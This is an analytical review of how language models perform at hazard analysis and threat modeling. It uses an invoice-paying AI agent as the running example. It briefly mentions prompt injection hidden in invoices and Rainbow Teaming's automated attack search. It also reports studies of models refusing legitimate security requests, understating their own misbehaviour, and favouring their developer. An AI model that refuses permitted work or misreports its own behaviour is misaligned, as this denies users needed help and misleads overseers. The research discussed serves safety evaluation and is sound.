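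The sentences are almost identical, but the second is nonsense, since refusing an invoice doesn't cause a double payment. A single wrong word can make a scenario invalid while barely changing its similarity score.

Invalid scenarios create work for whoever reviews them. Gemini wrote the most, with an average of 34.3 per worksheet. Applying the lowest and highest valid shares among the four models gives this range:

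34.3 × 0.19 ≈ 6.5 valid scenarios

34.3 × 0.37 ≈ 12.7 valid scenarios

The reviewer would therefore keep about 6 to 13 scenarios and reject 22 to 28. At five minutes each, the review would take almost three hours, or 14 to 26 minutes for every valid scenario. The cheapest model, LLAMA, produced a worksheet for about one cent, so nearly all the cost comes from the review. An expert could dismiss absurd scenarios in seconds, but plausible mistakes take longer to check, and a tired reviewer might accept them.

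Some of the rejected scenarios could be real dangers missing from the expert's worksheet, but that probably doesn't explain most of the rejections.

The models' safeguards were also heavily weighted toward procedures, which people must remember to follow. For the invoice agent, a procedural safeguard would tell the clerk to check account numbers carefully, while a technical one would prevent the agent from paying any account that isn't in the supplier records. A worksheet full of procedural safeguards can make a system look well protected when they all depend on one busy clerk.

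Models have also had trouble with other structured methods. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out an STPA and a FRAM alone. Neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its own answers to earlier prompts. The second failure is serious in STPA because each step depends on the one before. For example, a model might note in the second step that the clerk's screen doesn't show the account number, then fail to use this in the fourth step to explain how the clerk approves a payment to a fraudster.

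*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a more positive result, with language models completing tasks within real STPA models at high accuracy. The two results may be compatible, because filling in one entry of an analysis that already has a sound structure is easier than building the whole analysis.

Some earlier results are mainly of historical interest. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) used STPA's guidewords to ask ChatGPT, then running GPT-3, 78 questions about a water heater. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers. They described three versions of the heater, and incorrect text rose from 11% of the words for the simplest version to 36% for the most complex. In one answer, ChatGPT wrongly stated that the valve letting water into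 the tank had no effect on the temperature of the water coming out. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to emergency braking and electricity demand, and also found ChatGPT unreliable without human intervention.

In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 about six consumer products with a history of safety recalls, including hammers, window blinds and bath toys. Product safety professionals rated the answers and thought the model was better at brainstorming possible failures and remedies than at giving guidance, which they found too generic and occasionally outlandish. Newer models probably make fewer plain errors, but they may still produce a generic list when the prompt contains only a generic description.

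### How many known threats do models find?

To measure recall, researchers need a system whose threats they already know. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two applications that their makers had deliberately filled with security flaws for practice. One is a banking application with 63 known flaws. Ten of them are in an AI customer support agent, so this test is the closest of these to the invoice agent.

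The researchers compared a threat modeling tool they had built around GPT-5 with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which uses STRIDE to derive threats from a diagram. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one listed threat described it or the condition that makes it exploitable.

| Tool and input | Flaws covered, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool, diagram | 35 (56%) |
| GPT-5, diagram | 46 (73%) |
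| GPT-5, diagram and some documentation | 54 (86%) |
| GPT-5, diagram and more documentation | 52 (83%) |
| GPT-5, the two lists with documentation merged | 58 (92%) |

The best GPT-5 lists covered all 10 flaws in the support agent, while Microsoft's tool covered none. Documentation helped, but adding more of it did not by itself improve the results further. In the other application, GPT-5 covered all seven known flaws and Microsoft's tool covered four.

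This is the strongest evidence that a fairly recent model can list most of the threats to an AI application, but models may do less well on real systems. Both test cases are practice applications with textbook flaws, which a model is especially likely to know. They may also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk. And because the flaws are all technical, the test doesn't show whether the model would have identified a non-technical threat, such as a clerk who approves payments in batches.

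The test also doesn't measure precision, because Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives. After another model removed items it judged to be made up, they treated every remaining threat as valid, even if it matched no known flaw. That is defensible because a system can face threats beyond its planted flaws, but a reviewer would still have to read the whole list.

Because the true total is known, these results can also be used to check capture-recapture. If the merged list combines the two lists, the two lists shared 54 + 52 − 58 = 48 flaws. The estimated total is then 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5, which suggests that the merged list is practically complete, but it missed five flaws.

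Recall also depends on how finely researchers divide the threats. In Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *ACSE-Eval*, security engineers spent over 2,500 hours preparing threat models for 100 cloud systems. The researchers then measured how many of the experts' categories appeared in the models' answers. GPT-4.1, tested in 2025 with three worked examples and a description of how the components connect, had these scores:

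| Set of categories | Share of the experts' categories found |
|---|---|
| STRIDE | 98.7% |
| OWASP Top 10 | 90.0% |
| MITRE ATT&CK | 49.9% |

STRIDE has only six categories, so a model could score 100% by naming all six for every system. ATT&CK has far more categories, each for a specific technique, so guessing is much less effective. The answers are the same quality in all three rows, but a vendor could truthfully advertise a recall of either 99% or 50%. The lower figure is more useful to a company deciding what to fix, because "tampering" is almost certainly possible somewhere in the invoice agent and the company needs to know where.

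Worked examples in the prompt don't help every model. With the same description of the components, they raised GPT-4o's STRIDE score from 66% to 84% but lowered the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 58% to 20%.

Language models have done worse in comparisons with lists that people wrote than in the test with planted flaws. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with threat models by novices and experts. All the threat models covered two systems that identify people by their physical features. The tools did poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts had listed. Prompting affected the results about as much as the choice of underlying model, so a company could gain as much from improving its prompt as from changing its model.

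*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (Zelenskiy and Sadovykh, 2025) tested o1, o3 and Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, using either one agent or two working together. The models listed some plausible threats that weren't among the 745, but their lists lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work.

In Esposito's 2024 comparison, two human experts were more accurate than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though slower. But in an earlier study from the same group, a model with extra training on preliminary security risk analyses outperformed six experts at that narrower task. Both studies used models that are now old.

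### Sorting threats that somebody else has found

Some studies give a model a threat and ask which STRIDE categories it belongs to. Classifying a threat is easier than finding one, so poor results would be worrying.

AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six threats to 5G phone networks. Each threat required a yes-or-no answer for each of six categories, making 36 answers in all. The best model got 72% right on average. But the correct answer was "no" in 22 of the 36 cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 61%.

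The models often missed the later consequences of an attack. Nearly all of them classified eavesdropping only as information disclosure. The reference answer also included spoofing and tampering, because an attacker can alter or replay what they intercept. The same omission would matter for the invoice agent, because a fraudster who reads a supplier's emails can then write a convincing fake invoice, which is a bigger danger than the loss of private information.

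Other answers counted as errors are debatable. Every model classified a fake network component as spoofing, which fits the usual definition of pretending to be someone else. The reference answer was only information disclosure, because it was based on the effect on the phone's user. The researchers acknowledge that their classification may not be the only correct one.

A year later, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on the same six threats. The best configuration had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 69% after deductions for unusable answers. Always answering "yes" would have scored 56%, and only eight configurations did better. Some answers contained invented categories or computer code, others were blank, and none expressed uncertainty.

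These were all small models from the Llama family, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026. They are relevant to a company that wants to keep its system description private by running a small model on its own computers. The models with extra training in security did not consistently beat the general ones, so such a company can't rely on that training to make up for a model's small size.

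### Do newer models still have these problems?

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine much newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It used 3,000 cases from the car industry, 1,000 of them for the test itself. In every case the car produces drive force the driver didn't ask for, but the circumstances vary. Each model had to describe the dangerous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. Another model scored the answers against those of certified safety engineers, and its scores agreed closely with human experts' ratings on a sample of 180.

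On a scale from 0 to 1, most models scored close to 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for the logic of the dangerous event was 0.20, by GPT-5.5. The models usually recognized the malfunction and the collision but left out circumstances that affect the danger, such as a bend, a slippery surface or the distance to the car in front. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 meters ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerated on a straight road and hit the vehicle ahead.

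Part of the low score may be unfair. The scenario that Wu and colleagues print for this case doesn't mention a hill, so the model had no basis for including one. The scenario does give the distance of 33 meters, which the model left out. That omission matters because the distance determines whether the driver has time to brake.

The models were also poor at judging how serious each case was. GPT-5.5 had the best F1 score for the final risk class, at 0.26. A few simple rules scored 0.17, which beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the models wrongly put 41% of the more serious cases in the lowest class, up from 15%. A company that used a model's ratings to shorten its list could therefore remove real threats.

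*SAFARI* gives the model a malfunction, so it doesn't test whether the model can identify one itself. It shows that a recent model can write a convincing account of a hazard while omitting what makes the hazard dangerous. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, which includes 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, warns that an "illusion of understanding" may lead researchers to trust unsafe answers.

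A threat model that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for a piece of code drew a similar complaint in May 2026. Shostack + Friends' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, a post on threat modeling expert Adam Shostack's website, calls it "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine." The model's list of assets mixed things worth stealing, ways of attacking and the effects of an attack, which makes the list hard to act on. The post also objects that the model started with assets and attackers, but this is less clearly a mistake, since the teams using eSTRIDE started with assets and found more high-priority threats. The post doesn't dispute the coding flaws the model listed, such as passwords stored as plain text. This threat model is only one example, and the site sells training in threat modeling.

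### Findings that someone can check

A model's false alarms do the least harm when it is looking for coding flaws, because a programmer can often confirm a flaw by running the code. In *PROBE*, for example, a panel of models checked a sample of reported bugs by trying to trigger them. Even if a model produces many false alarms for each real flaw, tests like these can rule out most of them with little effort.

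Many findings of a hazard analysis can't be tested the way a reported software bug can. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that safety engineering is hard to measure with the kind of benchmarks that have helped AI progress quickly in software development. Siddique also says AI assistance could create blind spots that nobody notices until there is an accident. A model's success at finding bugs is therefore weak evidence that it can find the hazards in an organization.

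The threats to the invoice agent vary in how easily the company could check them:

| Threat on the list | How the company could check it |
|---|---|
| The agent obeys instructions hidden in an invoice | Send such an invoice to a test copy of the agent |
| The agent pays an invoice twice if it arrives twice | Send the test copy the same invoice twice |
| The clerk approves large payments without reading them | Look at how many approvals the clerk gives per minute |
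| The clerk comes to trust the agent too much | Add some false invoices over several months and see how many the clerk catches |
| An important supplier loses patience over late payments and leaves | Ask the payables manager, since no safe test exists |

A successful attack on the test copy proves that the threat is real, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because different wording might work. For threats that involve people, the company can sometimes find evidence in its records, but it has to know where to look and may have to wait. Somebody who knows the supplier has to judge whether the last threat is real.

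The wording of a threat also affects whether anyone can check it. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti write in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that a useful description identifies the design flaw and proposes a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and is specific to the system. A reviewer can test "The agent pays again if a supplier resends an invoice under a new file name" in a minute, but will probably leave "regulatory non-compliance" on the list because nobody can disprove it. The company could ask the model to state what evidence would show that each threat is real, then review the threats that are quickest to check first.

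## How are lists written by language models biased?

If a company asks a language model for a hundred threats to its invoice agent, many will probably be duplicates in different words. The list is also likely to lean toward threats people have often written about, whatever the prompt mentions, and items that would fit almost any system. Adding a second model helps somewhat, but different models miss many of the same threats.

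### How much do the answers repeat?

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) reports how often a model repeated itself when listing research ideas rather than threats. The model generated 4,000 ideas on each of several topics. Software scored how similar in meaning each idea was to every earlier one, with 1 meaning identical, and treated any idea that scored above 0.8 as a duplicate. Only 200 ideas, or 5%, remained. The share of new ideas fell as the model generated more, and the total number of distinct ideas leveled off.

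The real number of different ideas is probably above 200, because with so many comparisons, some different ideas will score above 0.8 by chance. If this happens for only 1% of pairs, then once the software has 200 ideas to compare against, it will wrongly discard about 87% of new ideas that differ from all of them.

Repetition is easy to overlook because each item can be good on its own. Reviewers in the same study rated the system's selected ideas as more novel than those of human experts (5.6 versus 4.8 on a ten-point scale). Someone who reads the first ten threats on a list of a hundred may be impressed and not notice that the other ninety repeat them.

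Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar answers were within and between models. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

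Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. The pairs Jiang and colleagues measured scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

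Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly in 750 metaphors for time written by 15 models, and found that 80.5% compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since ancient Greece. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares models' ideas with people's and finds that the models' ideas cover a substantially narrower range.

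### Why training narrows the output

A language model first learns to predict text, so it tends to produce whatever usually comes next. Developers then train it on human ratings of its answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this second stage narrows the output because people prefer familiar text. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, meaning the one to which a model without this training gives a higher probability. Apart from random noise, the rating follows this formula:

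rating = true usefulness + α × log(original probability)

The estimate of α in *Verbalized Sampling* is 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplies the probabilities. In theory, training on such ratings makes the probability of an answer proportional to:

(original probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α / β

Here β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behavior. Because α is positive, γ is above 1, so the training exaggerates existing differences. Suppose three threats to the invoice agent are equally useful to know about, and the original model would name them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If γ is 3, the trained model names them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time.

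*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests in which models that had to choose among equally likely options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that this narrowing increases at every stage of the training that follows text prediction.

These results come from separate requests that each asked for one answer. A model that writes a hundred threats in a single list can avoid repeating the same words but may still repeat the same idea, for example by listing "forged invoice", "fake supplier bill" and "fraudulent payment request" as separate threats.

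### Are several models like several experts?

Evidence suggests that asking five models is not as good as asking a panel of five independent experts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of 1,321 AI researchers asked the same question answered between 0% and 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, so Kauk thinks they are probably echoing published opinion.

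Models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this is especially true of accurate models and of models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

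For a list of threats, this is a reason to merge the models' lists instead of taking a vote. If the company keeps only the threats that most models listed, it will discard any real threat that only one model found. Agreement may still help to identify false items. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) had five models search security records for signs of an attack, and each false alarm usually came from only one or two of them. The models may have shared few false alarms because there are far more ways to be wrong about a security record than about a multiple-choice question.

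Using a second model adds somewhat more than rerunning the first. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the errors that models reported when reviewing the same material. Two runs of one model shared 52% to 62% of their combined findings, while runs of different models shared 37% to 46%. At those rates, with 20 items per list, a second run of the same model would add about six new items, and a different model would add about eight.

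The closest measurement for hazards comes from *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, in which four models each did an STPA of the same AI tool. The researchers then searched each analysis for keywords from 21 general principles of good safety analysis and eight specific to AI tools.

| Model | Unsafe control actions | General principles covered | AI-tool principles covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 9 | 3 |
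| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 12 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 15 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 17 | 8 |
| All four merged | Not counted | 17 | 8 |

The other three models covered no principle that Claude Sonnet 4 had missed. But the models' instructions contained all the principles, and a keyword scan can't show whether the other models added specific hazards. The table is better evidence that models differ greatly in thoroughness than that merging their lists is pointless.

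Different models can also miss the same kind of hazard. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) gave five models 20 scenarios in which several sensors each read 70% to 95% of their own limits. Workplace safety standards treat combined exposures as a concern, but all five models consistently called the conditions safe because no single reading was over its limit. They were nearly perfect when one reading exceeded its limit. The $9,800 payment for a $98 repair was a similar combination, so adding four more models might not have revealed it.

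Sometimes one model does identify something the others miss. In AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy's test, only Gemini 2.5 Pro identified that one of the phone network threats could give an attacker extra privileges. No published study seems to have compared several models' threat lists with several independent experts' lists for the same system, so we don't know how many models would add as much as one more expert.

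### What do the lists lean toward?

Models learn from published text, so their lists probably favor threats that people write about often. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, offers some support for this. The researchers ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that has a language model apply STRIDE, on five versions of the system. It produced 124 threat scenarios, all of which matched threats already in the researchers' own catalog. This could mean that the tool repeats known threats or that the catalog was thorough.

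Language models may also overrepresent dramatic threats, since they learn from the same slanted news coverage as people, but for threat lists this is still conjecture.

A more familiar complaint is that the items are generic. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia write in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (2026) that models asked for AI risks often default to general concerns such as privacy or bias. Models may leave out specific details even when the prompt contains them, as Wu and colleagues found with car accidents. A reviewer can check for generic items by replacing "invoice agent" with "payroll system" in each one. If the item still makes sense, as "regulatory non-compliance" does, it needs more detail before anyone can act on it.

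The prompt can also narrow the list. If the company asks how criminals could steal from it, the answer will probably not include a faint decimal point. This effect of the question's wording is conjecture, but there is some evidence that the system description can have a similar effect. In one test for *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a short description of the AI tool mentioned its audit log but not its comparison of several models' answers. The resulting analysis covered logging but not the comparison, even though the models' instructions contained a principle about it.

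Finally, a model may decline to discuss dangerous subjects. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained terms associated with attacks. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models that refuse in this way can reject harmless requests and still answer disguised harmful ones.

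Neither work tested threat lists. A model would probably still name hidden instructions as a threat to the invoice agent, but it might refuse to write an example that the company could use in a test. If the model refuses outright, the company at least knows that something is missing. It would be worse if the model left out a threat without saying so, and nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

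### Is a model a fair source on threats from AI?

The invoice company may be asking a model about an agent that runs on the same model. Evidence is mixed on whether a model's answer understates the danger in such cases.

When Kauk asked language models for the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, 88% of their answers were loss of control over AI, 10% were competitive pressure, 1% were failures within organizations, and almost none were malicious use. The answers therefore showed no bias toward blaming people instead of AI. But each answer could name only one cause, and a threat list with similar proportions would include too few threats from fraudsters and overworked clerks.

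Models can also identify hazards in AI tools without much prompting. In a test in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, two older models analyzed the tool they were part of. Their instructions didn't include a list of principles, but they covered an average of about five of the eight principles specific to AI tools. However, these principles concern matters such as logging and version control, not whether the model might deceive its users.

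Models are less reliable about their own behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' reports of their behavior with test results and found that the reports understated how often the behaviors occurred by 19 percentage points on average. The average of other models' reports about themselves was at least as accurate as a model's own report, which suggests that the report reflects little special self-knowledge. The company would learn more about how often the agent misreads faint invoices by testing it on a hundred of them than by asking it.

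Language models differ in how much they favor their own developer. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested 21 models on 206 negative news stories about the seven companies that made them. Models from some companies played down their own developer's controversies, while models from other companies didn't. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models estimated the chance that language models will lead to human-level AI, in response to versions of a post that tagged different companies. Some models gave higher estimates when the post tagged their own developer, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not, and Gemini gave lower ones.

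None of these studies tested whether a model omits threats when the system being analyzed contains that same model. The company could test this by submitting the same description several times, changing only the name of the model inside the agent. It could also get one of its lists from another developer's model.

### Which remedies work?

Zhang and colleagues suggest asking for several answers with their probabilities ("Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities"). In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. But much of the benefit may come from just asking for a list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers to simple questions when it listed up to 100 answers, and 87% when it also gave probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

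Lists also added variety to the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, where 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors instead of one. Anyone who asks for threats is probably already asking for a list, so asking for probabilities as well may gain little. It could also cause confusion, because the model might give the likelihood of each threat instead of the likelihood of each answer.

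Telling a model to be original has a limited effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or obvious choices, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

Assigning roles to models looks more promising. Zhou and colleagues had language-model agents play people affected by a companion chatbot, such as a parent, a pharmacist and a policymaker. Each role could suggest further roles, and the agents passed risks to one another through a network. On a five-point scale, the novelty of their risks was about 1.1 points higher than for a single model and 0.5 points higher than for agents without the network. The agent playing a product manager raised incompatibility with existing infrastructure, while the one playing a parent raised unhealthy dependence on the chatbot.

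However, the scores came from human ratings of 244 risks that AI practitioners wrote in workshops, and the comparison counted only risks on the models' lists that matched one of these. A risk that no practitioner had thought of therefore received no credit for novelty. The models' lists also matched only 108 of the 244 practitioner risks (44%), so the roles did not replace the practitioners. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also cautions that simulated experts may vary less than real ones. A simulated clerk might mention fatigue without knowing what a real clerk knows about the last afternoon of the month.

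The roles may be more useful as a starting point for people. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues had 11 teams of young chatbot users explore the consequences of risks from a report. The six teams given the agents' report identified more risks, particularly systemic ones, than the five given the practitioners' report.

Changing the system description can help, but the evidence is thin. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compared three descriptions of the same tool:

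| Length of description | Unsafe control actions | AI-tool principles covered |
|---|---|---|
| 66 words | 60 | 4 of 8 |
| 227 words | 48 | 3 of 8 |
| 490 words | 80 | 8 of 8 |

The longest description gave the best coverage, but partly because the analysis was longer. For the invoice agent, the company could write one description from the clerk's point of view and another from a supplier's, then merge the results. It could also add new material between requests, such as records of disputed payments. In *Nova* (2024), a model planned searches for new papers between rounds of generating research ideas, and this produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas.

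Removing duplicates shows how many different threats a list contains. Software that compares words misses many duplicates. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, comparing by meaning found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches. But comparing by meaning can also remove items that aren't duplicates. Up to a third of the pairs of different ideas that Schaeffer and colleagues examined scored above 0.8 for similarity. "The agent pays the wrong account because it misread a digit" and "The agent pays the wrong account because a fraudster changed the record" would probably score high, yet they need different safeguards. Software should group similar items and leave a person to decide which to merge.

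### How do the biases compare?

Models are biased in similar ways to unguided experts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between the forecasting errors of language models and the errors people made before ChatGPT existed. Models seem to have learned people's misjudgments along with their knowledge. A guideword study is biased differently, because its grid makes the team consider dull deviations as well as memorable ones. The table's entry for models is the least certain, because few of the studies behind it used threat lists.

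| Method | Leans toward | Tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Guideword study | Departures from the design, in one part at a time, during normal operation | Start-up and maintenance, misunderstandings, and combinations of small problems |
| Unguided experts | Vivid or recent threats, and those from the experts' own work | Dull or slow losses, and threats outside the experts' experience |
| Model-written list | Widely published threats, generic items, and whatever the prompt mentions | Local habits, details missing from the description, and combinations of small problems |

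## Does combining the methods cover more threats?

A merged threat list contains everything on the original lists, so combining methods can't lower recall unless someone deletes a real threat. Recall rises more when the methods miss different threats. The order of the methods probably matters too, because people who see a language model's list first may search less hard for threats that aren't on it. The experiments so far are small, and apparently no one has published a trial of all three methods on one AI system.

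### The arithmetic of merging lists

Suppose one list contains 70% of the threats to the invoice agent and another contains 60%. If their omissions are independent, 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the threats are missing from both lists, so the merged list contains 88%.

Omissions are seldom independent, because some threats are hard for everybody to think of. If r is the correlation between the two lists' omissions, the share of threats that both miss is:

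0.3 × 0.4 + r × √(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4)

| Correlation between omissions | Missed by both lists | Recall of the merged list |
|---|---|---|
| −0.53 (lowest possible) | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.80 (highest possible) | 30% | 70% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second list adds 7 percentage points instead of 18. At the highest possible correlation, it adds nothing.

A short list can therefore add more than a long one that misses the same threats as the existing list. If the existing list covers 70% of the threats, a list that covers only 30%, but whose omissions are independent, would raise the total to 79%. An hour with the clerk might help the company more than a hundred-item list from a second model.

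Merging the lists also adds false items. Suppose there are 100 real threats, the first list has 70 of them and 10 false items, and the second has 60 of them and 90 false items. At a correlation of 0.5, the merged list has about 77 real threats and up to 100 false items, so its precision falls from 88% to as low as 44%. Rejecting the second list's false items at five minutes each would take 7.5 hours, for a gain of seven threats. That could still be worthwhile if one of those seven threats is fraud.

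### Filling a grid with a model

The main way to combine a structured method with a language model is to have ordinary software generate the questions and the model answer them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that does this for STPA. The model first proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. The software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot with either an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. For every unsafe control action, the software adds a slot for a constraint that would prevent it.

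One slot for the invoice agent would be "clerk, approve payment, too early". A model writing a free list could leave out timing, but to fill this slot it has to write something about timing.

The researchers ran the tool with models from five developers on a car's emergency brakes, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the most unsafe control actions, an average of 183 per system, and GPT-4o listed the fewest, an average of 45. Each command has four slots, so 183 entries require at least 46 commands and 45 entries require at least 12. The models must have drawn control structures of different sizes, marked different numbers of slots as inapplicable, or both.

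A grid covers only the controllers and commands in it. If the model leaves out the employee who edits supplier records, the software creates no slots for that employee, and the finished grid still looks complete. Running the same model again may not reveal the problem. When four of the models repeated their analyses, the number of entries varied by 12% or less in 11 of 12 cases, so a model that wrote short analyses kept writing short ones.

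Slots marked "not applicable" are also worth checking, because the tool gave that label to eight answers that DeepSeek-V3 broke off partway through. The tool logs such cases, but someone who reads only the table could think the model had answered "not applicable".

Detailed instructions seem to improve the tool's answers. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a safety standard or skipping a type of unsafe control action, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. A list of 21 principles for safety analysis raised the average from 1.03 to 1.85, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. But safety engineers have not independently scored the tool's analyses, so its recall and precision are unknown.

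### Letting people draw the diagram

People can reduce the risk of an incomplete grid by drawing the control structure themselves. In the tool built by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, engineers supply the losses, hazards and diagram, and the model generates unsafe control actions and scenarios, which the engineers accept or reject. In a test on an aircraft's wheel brakes, annotators rated 39 of GPT-4o's 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They rated 49 of its 50 scenarios correct and useful.

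The second result is probably too favorable. The prompt included hazards from other systems, such as a satellite that can't collect data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards like these. The annotators accepted all 22, although a scenario about a satellite's communications doesn't help somebody analyzing aircraft brakes. The brake example also comes from the *STPA Handbook*, which the model may have seen in training.

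The model's speed helps most when the grid grows quickly. Raeisdanaei and colleagues note that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. A model can draft all of these in minutes, but a person still has to read them.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) give a more extreme example in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, where they analyzed an app that uses a language model to recommend hiking trails. With GPT-4o's help, they listed 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 losses those groups could suffer, and 1,159 hazards that could cause those losses. The model produced the hazards in a few minutes for under $2. It then merged them into 50, while a person controlled how finely to divide them.

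The researchers say they would not have anticipated some of the results, such as the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. For the invoice agent, the same approach might reveal that one late payment could leave a small supplier unable to pay its staff. But merging an average of 23 hazards into one can easily remove the detail that made one of them worth knowing. Reading all 1,159 hazards at ten seconds each would take more than three hours, not counting the time needed to judge whether they were real. The paper argues for the approach with one example and doesn't compare the list with one written by experts.

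### Grids that combine conditions

HAZOP teams and language models both tend to miss combinations of small problems. *ARGOS* addresses this for household robots by using software to combine up to three risk factors at a time and a model to work out what could happen. For example, a robot might be carrying hot soup while a child runs around. An emergency stop would prevent a collision, but braking suddenly could spill the soup on the child. Someone who considered the child and the soup separately would probably recommend the emergency stop.

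The researchers expanded 48 starting situations into 365 hazards this way, and report that the method found more rare risks than ordinary prompting did. But it depends on rules that experts wrote in advance, such as one linking a child to unpredictable movement. A risk factor missing from those rules is less likely to appear in the combinations.

The company could do the same with its agent. One list of conditions might include a faint decimal point, a purchase order that covers a whole year, a payment below the approval limit, and a clerk on holiday. The first three together produce the $9,800 payment for a $98 repair.

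Researchers also use grids to test models automatically. Rainbow Teaming, published in 2024, sorts attacks on a language model into a grid by type of harm and style of attack. One model rewrites existing attacks to fill each cell, and another judges whether the new version works better than the one already there. Later methods build on the same idea. Filling every cell keeps the search from just collecting many variations of one successful attack, but the people who choose the categories decide which kinds of attack the search can find.

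### Four ways to divide the work

Siddique gives a mathematical model of what happens when people and AI work on a safety analysis together. It assumes that a person alone finds 85% of the safety issues and the AI alone finds 65%. These are the predictions:

| How they work | Share of issues found |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 85% |
| The AI writes a draft and a person reviews it | 68% |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then merge their lists | 88% |
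| A person does the analysis and the AI does the formatting and paperwork | 84% |
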